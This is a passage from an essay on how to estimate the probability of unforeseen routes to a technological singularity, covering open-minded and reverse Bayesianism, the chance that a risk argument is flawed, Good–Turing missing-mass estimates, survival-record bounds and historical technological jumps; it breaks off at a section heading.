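In 2016 the philosophers Silvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn turned the catch-all into a procedure called open-minded Bayesianism. As Sterkenburg and de Heide describe it, a new hypothesis takes its starting credence from the catch-all, and the older hypotheses keep theirs. Suppose the analyst thinks of a third explanation, that progress only seemed to speed up because the answers to the index's test questions had leaked into the models' training data. She moves 0.04 from the catch-all to this hypothesis, leaving 0.06 in the catch-all. The older two stay at 0.6 and 0.3, so the ratio between them is still 2 to 1.

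She sets these figures as if she had thought of the leak before hearing about the small laboratory, and then applies that evidence to all three explanations. She thinks that if there was a leak, the laboratory had a 50 percent chance of showing the jump.

| Explanation | Old starting credence | New starting credence | Likelihood of the evidence | Credence after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
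| More computing power | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1% | 18.75% |
| Better algorithms | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2% | 18.75% |
| Leaked answers | None | 0.04 | 50% | 62.5% |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.06 | Unknown | Set aside |

The last column assumes that one of the three stated explanations is right, because Barnard's problem still prevents any calculation for the catch-all. The leak is now the most probable explanation, based on evidence the analyst already had. The other two are equally probable, as they were before she thought of the leak.

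Wenmackers and Romeijn represent the catch-all's credence by a symbol with no fixed value. Sterkenburg and de Heide object that this leaves unclear whether anything limits how much probability a new hypothesis can take from the catch-all. A fixed value sets a clear limit, since all later hypotheses have to share it. A forecaster who has put 2 percent on unknown routes could not give a newly described route a starting credence of 3 percent, however good it looked. If she strongly wants to, her 2 percent was probably too low.

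### Hypotheses that fit too well

If an ordinary Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the true one, her predictions are guaranteed, with probability one, to approach the true probabilities as evidence accumulates. Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that an open-minded Bayesian can lose this guarantee, even after the true hypothesis is on her list. The cause is an endless supply of new hypotheses made to fit evidence she already has.

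Their proof uses a fair coin. Suppose the analyst gives the fair-coin hypothesis a credence of 0.9 and then sees 20 tosses. If the coin is fair, any particular sequence of 20 results has a chance of about one in a million. Somebody then proposes that the coin was bound to produce the exact sequence it did and has a 90 percent chance of landing heads next time. This hypothesis gives the past tosses a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule raises its credence relative to the fair-coin hypothesis by a factor of about a million. Even if it starts with a credence of one in 10,000, it ends up more than a hundred times as probable as the fair-coin hypothesis, which is true. The analyst's forecast of heads on the next toss rises from about 50 percent to nearly 90.

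Further tosses expose the mistake, but then another hypothesis arrives that fits the longer record perfectly. The catch-all need not be used up, because each new hypothesis can take half as much credence as the one before. A hypothesis that starts with half the credence needs only one more toss to make up the difference, since every toss of a fair coin doubles the advantage of a hypothesis made to fit. The philosopher John Earman had worried that later theories would get such small shares of the catch-all that they would stand little chance. Sterkenburg and de Heide think the real danger is that new theories keep gaining too much credence.

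The guarantee still holds if there is a limit to how many new hypotheses will ever arrive. For the general case, Sterkenburg and de Heide propose that a hypothesis should get no credit for evidence that came in before anyone stated it. They set the probability of the earlier evidence under the new hypothesis equal to the probability the analyst's own predictions gave that evidence at the time, so the old evidence doesn't change the hypothesis's credence. In the table, the leak would then have 0.04 out of 0.94, or about 4 percent, instead of 62.5 percent. They proved that with this change, and a fixed total for the catch-all, the analyst's predictions of the next result converge on the truth once the true hypothesis is on her list. They could not prove the same for predictions about the whole future.

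If there really was a leak, this repair throws away good evidence for it. Einstein's general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and physicists rightly counted this in its favour. With the universal list, simple hypotheses still get credit for explaining old evidence. A hypothesis that merely records 20 tosses, however, needs a program about 20 bits longer, so it starts with about a millionth of the credence, and this cancels the advantage of its perfect fit.

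Theories of a singularity can be abused in the same way as theories of the coin, because people usually write them after seeing the growth record they are supposed to explain. A curve with enough adjustable numbers will fit almost any such record. A better test is how well the curve fits later data, and the population curve of 1960 failed that test.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists reached a similar rule without a catch-all. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) build a person's list of possibilities from the actions she thinks are available and the consequences she thinks they could have. Each possible state of the world specifies one consequence for every action. With two actions and two consequences, there are 2 × 2 = 4 states. If she discovers a third consequence, there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, five of them new. If she discovers a third action instead, there are 2 × 2 × 2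 = 8 states, because each old state splits in two.

Karni and Vierø give historical examples of these discoveries. For Europeans after Columbus, syphilis was a new consequence of a familiar action. The nuclear chain reaction was a new action that produced electricity and explosions, which people already knew about. People can also discover a link they had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever.

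When evidence rules out a state, an ordinary Bayesian divides that state's probability among the remaining states in proportion to what they already have. Karni and Vierø reverse this process. When a new state is added, its probability comes from the old states in proportion to what they have, so the ratios between them do not change. If the analyst had started with probabilities of two-thirds and one-third and then given the leak 0.04, she would end up with 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The ratio between the first two is still 2 to 1, as it is with a catch-all, but both have shrunk because she had kept no probability in reserve.

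The rule does not fix how much probability the new states should get. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) points this out and proposes an extra assumption to narrow it down. Karni and Vierø (2016) modelled people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine and have beliefs about how likely this is, which brings back something much like a catch-all.

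Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, accept that the ratio rule may work in simple cases but deny that rationality always requires it. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This new possibility makes friendship more likely relative to an affair, so the ratio of those two probabilities ought to change.

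In another of their examples, the ratio between two probabilities changes even though you add no new outcome and only divide the old possibilities more finely. You are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you that its language might be easy or hard. You believe that the cinema's owner likes simple things, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you began at 50 percent for each genre. You now think there is an 80 percent chance that the language is easy, and that the chance of a thriller is 70 percent if it is easy and 30 percent if it is hard. The overall chance of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 percent.

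A defender of the rule could say that in these cases you first become aware of the new idea, with all ratios unchanged, and then learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens in between that would count as learning. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also uses two stages but divides them differently. A person first has to work out her new list of possibilities, and only then can she use a rule such as reverse Bayesianism to spread her credences over it. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, however, concludes that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results.

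Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that the catch-all makes sense. A person who defines it as everything outside her list needs some grasp of the whole range of possibilities, but by assumption she cannot describe part of that range. They admit that this argument may rule out too much, since people have credences in many propositions that they could not spell out. They conclude more firmly that nobody has shown that a rational person must have a catch-all.

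For routes to a singularity, keeping the old ratios is a reasonable default when a new route has no bearing on the others, but often it will. If someone described a new way for machines to build factory equipment, the chip-production loop would also become more likely compared with the software loop, because the main delay in chip production would be shorter. It also matters who describes the new route and why. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) raises the possibility that one person may widen another's list for strategic reasons. For example, a company that sells protection against a danger has a motive to describe it.

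### The chance that an argument is flawed

A simpler method needs only two hypotheses, that a particular argument is sound and that it is not. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed it for catastrophes that scientists calculate to be extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is really the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

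P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X assuming A. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million. The first adds just under one in a billion, so the total is a little over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

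A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of their papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. But the correction matters only when the original estimate is tiny, because adding one in a million to an estimate of 10 percent barely changes it.

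To judge how likely an argument is to be sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into a theory, a model and a calculation. The theory is the general science, the model applies it to the case, and the calculation gets numbers out of the model. If T and M mean that the theory and the model are good enough for the purpose, and C means that the calculation is correct, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Calculations go wrong surprisingly often, even when lives depend on them. Hospital studies suggest that about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses are wrong, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11 percent of statistical results. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

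The Castle Bravo nuclear test went wrong because the designers' model was flawed. On 1 March 1954, American scientists exploded a device in the Marshall Islands that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. Ord and colleagues say that the designers understood the relevant theory but left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. They made this mistake even though they were experts in a hard science and knew what was at stake. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

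Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory. He calculated how long the planet would take to cool, but nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which produces heat inside it. An analyst of singularities could likewise leave out a feedback loop that depends on a process not yet discovered, or one whose parts are all familiar, as the bomb's designers left out lithium-7.

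### The collider cases

Ord and colleagues tested the method on particle colliders. Before a collider at Brookhaven in the United States began operating, one analysis put the chance that it would make a dangerous strangelet at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps and relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, which is over a million times the estimated risk.

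The safety case turned out to have a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is not enough to show that such collisions are safe, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier estimate. So the conclusion of a safety argument can be true even if the argument is flawed, and P(X|not A) may be very small.

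At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the main worry was that collisions might create dangerous black holes. A 2008 safety study gave three arguments against this danger, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have left similar ones inside the Earth without doing harm. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If the three arguments were independent and each had a one in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in a million. They share some physics, so they are not fully independent, but together they are much stronger than any one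 of them.

Ord and colleagues praised the study's thoroughness but thought that it should not settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from a machine that might kill 6.5 billion people, then the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 percent, and they knew of no substantial argument for a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) puts the chance of a flaw much higher, at roughly 1 to 10 percent. At 10 percent, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1.5 in a million. One can reply that a flaw in a safety argument does not create a mechanism for disaster, but turning that reply into a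 probability takes judgement.

### An argument against a singularity

The same formula applies to arguments about a singularity. Suppose a careful analyst concludes from bottlenecks and diminishing returns that the chance of a singularity this century is 0.1 percent. You think her theory has a 95 percent chance of being adequate, her model has an 87 percent chance of being adequate if the theory is, and her calculation has a 97 percent chance of being correct. Multiplying these gives a P(A) of about 0.8. You also need the chance of a singularity if her argument is flawed.

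| P(X\|not A) | Contribution if the argument is sound | Contribution if it is flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.18% |
| 0.05 | 0.08% | 1.00% | 1.08% |
| 0.5 | 0.08% | 10.00% | 10.08% |

The total in the last row is 56 times the total in the first. The other inputs have much less effect. With P(X|not A) at 0.05, changing P(A) to 0.7 gives 1.57 percent and changing it to 0.9 gives 0.59 percent. If the analyst halves her own estimate to 0.05 percent, the total drops only to 1.04 percent. The answer depends mostly on P(X|not A), the input with the least evidence. The analyst can study bottlenecks for years and have colleagues check her sums, but she won't learn from this how likely a singularity is if she has misunderstood the subject. A record of how often similar arguments have failed would help her estimate P(A), but it would help much less with P(X|not A).

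The 1.08 percent covers more than unknown routes. If the argument is flawed, a singularity might still come by a route that people have described but the analyst wrongly dismissed. Suppose, as another guess, that described routes account for nine-tenths of the 5 percent in the middle row. Unknown routes then contribute 0.2 × 0.5 percent, or 0.1 percent.

The formula is more useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. If the analyst agrees that P(A) is 0.8 but insists that the overall chance is still 0.1 percent, then P(X|not A) must also be 0.1 percent. Her estimate is then the same whether or not her argument is sound, so the argument cannot be her reason for it. She needs another reason for her confidence, and critics can ask what it is.

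### Objections to the formula

Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about an argument is, in general, as likely to lower a risk estimate as to raise it. But when an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, practically any figure for the case where the argument fails will be higher. This is less certain when the estimate is 0.1 percent, because the figure could more plausibly be lower. If P(X|not A) were 0.01 percent, the total would fall to 0.082 percent. The formula also lowers high estimates, including Good's for an intelligence explosion. Suppose his argument had a 0.8 chance of being sound, and an explosion were 99 percent likely if it was sound and 5 percent likely if it wasn't. The total would then be about 80 percent.

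Ord and colleagues argue that the method is useful even though no argument can remove all doubt about itself, because each further independent argument reduces the doubt, as in the black hole study, and a small remainder can be acceptable. They also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having one team look for danger while another assesses the risk objectively. Independent arguments against a singularity are harder to find. For example, two arguments that both assume growth needs a steady supply of new ideas would both fail if growth came from machines that copied themselves.

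The formula applies to *Probing the Improbable* too, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and people should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10 percent chance that the right estimate is one in a million. The overall estimate is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The method also does not forbid every action that nobody can prove safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so the world seems just as likely to end if you hold on to the pencil, and the risks cancel out. Similarly, until someone describes the mechanism behind an unknown route to a singularity, nobody can tell which actions would make it more likely, so giving such a route some probability is not by itself a reason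 to avoid any particular action.

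## Estimating the unseen from what has been seen

A forecaster can estimate the probability of "something else" from past data if the same sort of event has happened many times before. An ecologist who has caught 200 butterflies can use them to estimate the chance that the next one will belong to a species she has not caught yet. An engineer can use past accidents to estimate the chance that the next one will have a new cause. This method needs a record of past events, and there is none for singularities, so people also turn to looser base rates, such as how long humanity has survived and how often technologies have jumped far ahead of their trends.

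### The Good–Turing estimate

Statisticians call the total probability of all the kinds missing from a sample the missing mass. The usual way of estimating it goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). This is the same Good who later described the intelligence explosion. If n is the number of observations and f1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

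missing mass ≈ f1 / n

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency logs 200 AI incidents and records one cause for each, and that 14 of the causes appear only once. Dividing 14 by 200 gives a 7 percent chance that the next incident will have a cause not in the log.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, leave out one observation at a time to explain how causes people have seen can reveal something about causes they have not. Suppose one incident is removed from the log and treated as the next to arrive. Its cause would be new only if it appears just once in the full log. If this is done for each of the 200 incidents in turn, 14 would have come as surprises. That proportion estimates the chance of a surprise after 199 incidents rather than 200, but one more entry makes little difference. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability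 Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, show that the method also works for many other events that depend on a sample, provided that removing one observation changes the event only slightly.

The estimate is fairly accurate for a log of this size. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, cite a proof that it is wrong on average by at most 1/n, which is half a percentage point here. They also derive an approximate formula for the average squared error:

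(1/n) × [2f2/n + (f1/n)(1 − f1/n)]

Here f2 is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If the log has 7 such causes, the typical error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the true chance of a new cause is probably between 4 and 10 percent.

An error that is small in percentage points can be large relative to a tiny risk. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) recounts that the relative error may never shrink to zero unless the probabilities of the rare kinds fall off in a regular way. If every common cause has turned up several times, and the only missing one has a one in a million chance of being behind any given incident, then no cause appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. That estimate is off by only one in a million, but anyone worried about rare catastrophes needs to tell a one in a million risk from no risk.

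### How many kinds are missing

The statistician Anne Chao proposed a minimum for the number of unseen kinds in 1984:

unseen kinds ≥ f1² / (2 f2)

With 14 causes seen once and 7 seen twice, the estimate is 14² / (2 × 7) = 14, so at least 14 causes are still missing from the log.

The formula is easiest to understand if all causes are equally common and each turns up λ times, on average, in a log of this length. If incidents arrive at random, the number of causes seen once should be about λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice about λ/2 times the number seen once. Here 14 causes were seen once and 7 twice, so λ is about 1 and the number never seen is also about 14. If some causes are rarer than others, more will be missing. Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator*, give a short proof that the expected number of unseen kinds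 is at least what the formula gives when applied to expected counts. The counts in a real log vary by chance, so 14 is only an estimate of the minimum. *STADS* (2018), which applies these methods to undiscovered software bugs, notes that Chao's figure is a good estimate of the actual number if the rarest kinds are about equally easy to detect.

No comparable formula gives a maximum for the number of missing causes. If 14 missing causes split a 7 percent chance equally, each has a half percent chance, but 14,000 much rarer causes could share the same 7 percent and leave a very similar log. The forecaster can therefore estimate how likely a surprise is without knowing how many different surprises are possible.

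She also cannot forecast very far ahead. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the standard forecast of how many new kinds will appear works well until the number of further observations equals the number already made, and can become unstable beyond that. The forecast is f1t − f2t² + f3t³ − …, where t is the number of further observations divided by the number already made. For another 600 incidents, t is 3, and the formula multiplies f5, the number of causes seen exactly five times, by 243, so a small chance variation in that count can outweigh the rest of the forecast.

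The Good–Turing and Chao estimates also depend heavily on the number of kinds seen only once, which is the easiest count to get wrong. Biologists who identify microbes from genetic sequences face this problem because a sequencing error can look like a rare species. If investigators had mislabelled five of the 14 one-off incidents, and these really had common causes, the chance of a new cause would drop to 4.5 percent and Chao's minimum from 14 to about 6. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) proposes a check that ignores the recorded number of one-off kinds and predicts it from the other counts.

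### Blind-spot mass

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) try to apply this reasoning to deployed machine-learning systems. They divide the situations a system may encounter into states, and define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states with fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. With a threshold of one example, this is the ordinary missing mass.

Pal and colleagues used 1,674 short recordings from wearable motion sensors, covering 12 activities such as walking and falling, and another 1,533 recordings of two people from a public dataset. They also sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis. With a threshold of five examples, blind-spot mass was about 95 percent for both the hospital data and the first set of recordings, once they had divided the recordings into fine enough states. They take the similar results in such different fields as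 a sign that poor coverage is a general problem.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends on how finely the states are divided. In the public dataset, adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number of states from 14 to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. Blind-spot mass rose each time. If every recording counted as its own state, blind-spot mass would be 100 percent.

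They also present the method as Good–Turing estimation but calculate their results from plain frequencies. A diagnosis with 3 of the 275 admissions gets a probability of 3/275, and one with no admissions gets zero. The 95 percent is therefore the share of existing examples that belong to thinly covered states. It is a useful warning about thin data, but it does not estimate the unseen because it includes nothing for states that are missing altogether. A state with few examples also does not necessarily cause errors, since a model may generalise from similar states.

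### What the estimates assume, and why a singularity does not fit

Good–Turing assumes that observations are independent, but incidents often come in clusters, for example when one faulty update affects a hundred customers. Pananjady and colleagues show that the estimate can then be badly wrong. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely causes, but nine times out of ten an incident repeats the cause of the one before it. A log of 200 incidents would contain only about 20 causes, so causes missing from the log would account for more than 99 percent of incidents in the long run. The Good–Turing estimate of that share would be only about 1 percent, because most causes in the log would come in runs and only about two would appear exactly once. Pananjady and colleagues correct for this by leaving out an incident's neighbours along with the incident itself, which works if the log is much longer than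 the runs. Past accelerations in human history are few and closely linked, since industry could not have grown as it did without the food that farming supplied.

These estimates also require the source of the observations to stay the same. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current technology rather than the future technology people worry about. An unknown route to a singularity might open only when some ability or number of machines passes a level not yet reached, in which case every observation so far would come from before that change.

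Finally, people have to agree on what counts as the same kind of event. A historian might treat the farming and industrial revolutions as two earlier breaks caused by accelerating growth. If she gives them different causes, each cause appears once, and the estimated chance that the next break will have a new cause is 2/2, or 100 percent. If she files both under "people found a new source of energy", no cause appears exactly once, and the estimated chance is zero.

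Some vagueness about categories is manageable. In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) extends the method from identical kinds to similar ones and proves that the worst-case error stays about the same. But the analyst must decide what counts as similar before looking at the data. Feldman and colleagues construct cases where the data determine which event to estimate, and no method can then recover its probability from the same data. Histories of singularity-like events have a similar problem, because people choose the categories after they know what happened.

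Even a perfect Good–Turing estimate would give only the frequency of new kinds, not how much harm they do. The 7 percent in the incident log could all be new ways for a chatbot to misspell a name, or it could include one that shuts down a power grid. Pal and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability of each state by a weight for its severity, and in their example a fall gets five times the weight of walking. But nobody can assign a severity weight to a cause that has not been described.

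### How long humanity has survived

A record of survival can put an upper limit on the risk from unknown causes without sorting them into categories. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated such a limit for all natural risks together, including undiscovered ones. They assumed a constant extinction rate of μ per year, which makes the chance of surviving for t years e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of one in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting that long, so they rule out any higher risk with near certainty.

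The table gives their limits, and then applies the same formula to two modern technologies.

| Record of survival | Yearly risk that would leave a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that would leave a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Nuclear weapons, 81 years | 1 in 36 | 1 in 6 |
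| ChatGPT and its successors, 4 years | 44% | 97% |

Eighty-one years with nuclear weapons rule out only very high risks, and four years with chatbots rule out almost nothing. We have no record of surviving a technology that nobody has invented. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that their limit covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and they note that a century ago extinction through nuclear weapons or climate change might have seemed extremely implausible. Arguing that a singularity is unlikely because none has happened in 200,000 years would be just as mistaken, since for nearly all that time there were no machines to cause one.

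Modern conditions can also make an old danger worse. A disease that once would have killed a single isolated group can now spread by plane. The limit is still somewhat useful here, because it shows how much modern conditions must have raised the risk for a given estimate to be right. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above one in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the strictest limit.

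Even for natural risks, using the record is open to an objection similar to the one Tegmark and Bostrom raised about the collider. Only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can ask how long it has survived. If developing science always takes 200,000 years, any species that asks will find a record at least that long, however dangerous its past.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that development need not take a fixed time. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction were one in 1,000, and a species took a million years on average to become capable of science. Nearly all species would die out before then. The few that succeeded would mostly have developed very fast, and would typically have a history of only about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years would therefore still be evidence against such a high risk. In their model of development as a single chance event, correcting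 for survivorship changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

The objection succeeds if early development is practically impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by about 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe. They also check their limits against other species, whose survival was much less closely tied to whether people would exist to study them. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even the highest extinction rate they cite for mammals is about 1.8 per million species a year. These checks make the limit fairly convincing for natural risks, but they don't extend it to new technology.

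### How often technologies jump

A base rate for sudden technological progress would have to come from the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for cases in which progress suddenly ran far ahead of its previous trend. It measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of at least 100 years large, and called it robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke an established trend.

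The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of ten years or more, produced by 63 events. Ten of these events caused jumps that were both large and robust, including the following.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a human-made object | 227 |
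| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. This is probably well above the rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and chose among them partly by how likely a jump seemed and how easily it could find data. AI Impacts left about fifty of the suggestions unexamined or unfinished, and it treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

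*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 of them, or 24 percent, had made a big jump, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be 4 in 50, which the author rounds up to about 10 percent. However, the judgements are quicker and more subjective, often based on little more than a Wikipedia article.

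Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve people expected. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. Compared with an exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But warship size had been following something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and compared with that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbolic growth did not continue, and by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

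Some jumps were predictable from a different trend. Grace points out that someone who watched rockets getting faster could have foreseen a leap in the speed of transatlantic weapons, even though that speed had been rising gradually with the speed of aircraft. A missile that coasts most of the way across the Atlantic has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to reach the other side. Nuclear weapons would have been much harder to predict, because they depended on newly discovered physics.

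Even when specialists see steady progress in a technology, its effects can surprise people who were not following it. One commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether progress in shipbuilding had seemed continuous to the Aztecs.

None of the ten events started a singularity, and several led to no further advances. After the Egyptians built their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The new superconductors sped up progress from 0.41 degrees a year to 5.7, but a faster rate is far from growth that keeps accelerating. The study is decent evidence that abrupt advances are not extremely rare. It doesn't give a frequency for singularities or show how many of the jumps had causes that nobody had described beforehand.

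### Ord's figure for unforeseen risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord nevertheless estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an unforeseen risk of human making will lead to an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential) within a hundred years. His estimate was 1 in 10 for AI that is not aligned with human values, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Unforeseen risks make up about a fifth of his total of 1 in 6.

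Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks is a personal judgement, and he warned readers not to treat his estimates as completely objective. To support it, he asked what risks the scientists of 1930 would have listed for the following century. They would have missed most of the dangers in his book, and he saw no sign that people were discovering new ones more slowly. This is a good reason to expect more surprises, but none of the risks missing from that imagined list has caused an existential catastrophe so far, so a person could accept the whole argument and still choose 1 in 300. Ord returned to the main risks in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but did not give a new figure for unforeseen ones.

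He said that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put this one between 1 in 10 and 1 in 90. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a largely admiring post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that even this range may be too narrow and that such estimates may be uncertain by orders of magnitude. Its author was surprised that Ord rated unforeseen risks so far above nuclear war, but did not lean towards a higher or lower figure.

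A commenter on the post argued that the figure was too high, because if unforeseen risks had a 3 percent chance of killing everyone, disasters that kill, say, a tenth of humanity should be much more common. Wars and natural pandemics follow this pattern, with many small ones for each very large one. Others replied that some dangers have no common small version. An AI able and willing to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill everyone, and dangers that do have small versions tend to become known. They added that most unforeseen risks will probably come from technology that does not exist yet, so they have had no time to cause small disasters. This last reply is the most convincing, but it only answers the commenter's objection and is not evidence for Ord's figure.

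*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to such numbers more generally. It accepts that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but argues that governments still have to set priorities and that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to help them. The objection is stronger for unforeseen risks. People can at least argue over how AI might cause a catastrophe, but they have nothing comparable to examine when nobody has described the risk.

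Ord's 1 in 30 is also not an estimate of the chance that an unknown route will lead to a singularity. His figure could include a new kind of weapon that involves no accelerating growth, and it would exclude a singularity that turned out well.

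## What forecasts and trend measurements can show

A personal judgement such as Ord's 1 in 30 would deserve more trust if forecasters had done well on similar questions. Measurements might also help, because an unknown route to a singularity could speed up a trend before anyone could explain why. But two well-known arguments suggest that some things cannot be foreseen however good the data are.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

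In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.

The reason for the claim about knowledge is that anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would have made the discovery today. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man has to explain it, and in doing so he invents it himself. Popper also argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a computer, can work out its own future results in advance, and that the same holds for a whole society.

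People can predict that a discovery will happen, roughly when, or what its effects will be, even though an unknown route by definition can't be described in advance. H. G. Wells foresaw atomic bombs without knowing how one would work. Engineers in the 1970s could not have described the chip factories of 2014, yet those who expected chip density to keep doubling every two years were right for decades. Popper accepted that his argument against predicting history covers only developments that new knowledge can influence. The number of 30-year-olds in 2040, for example, depends mostly on births that have already taken place.

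Chip density was predictable because it depended on many small discoveries, none of which mattered much on its own. Forecasts are more likely to fail when one change alters the overall rate, as coal did for population growth. An unknown route to a singularity would be a change of that kind. Popper's argument therefore does little to weaken a forecast of when a known feedback loop will speed up, but it greatly weakens the assumption that nothing else will happen first.

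### Vinge's claim about greater minds

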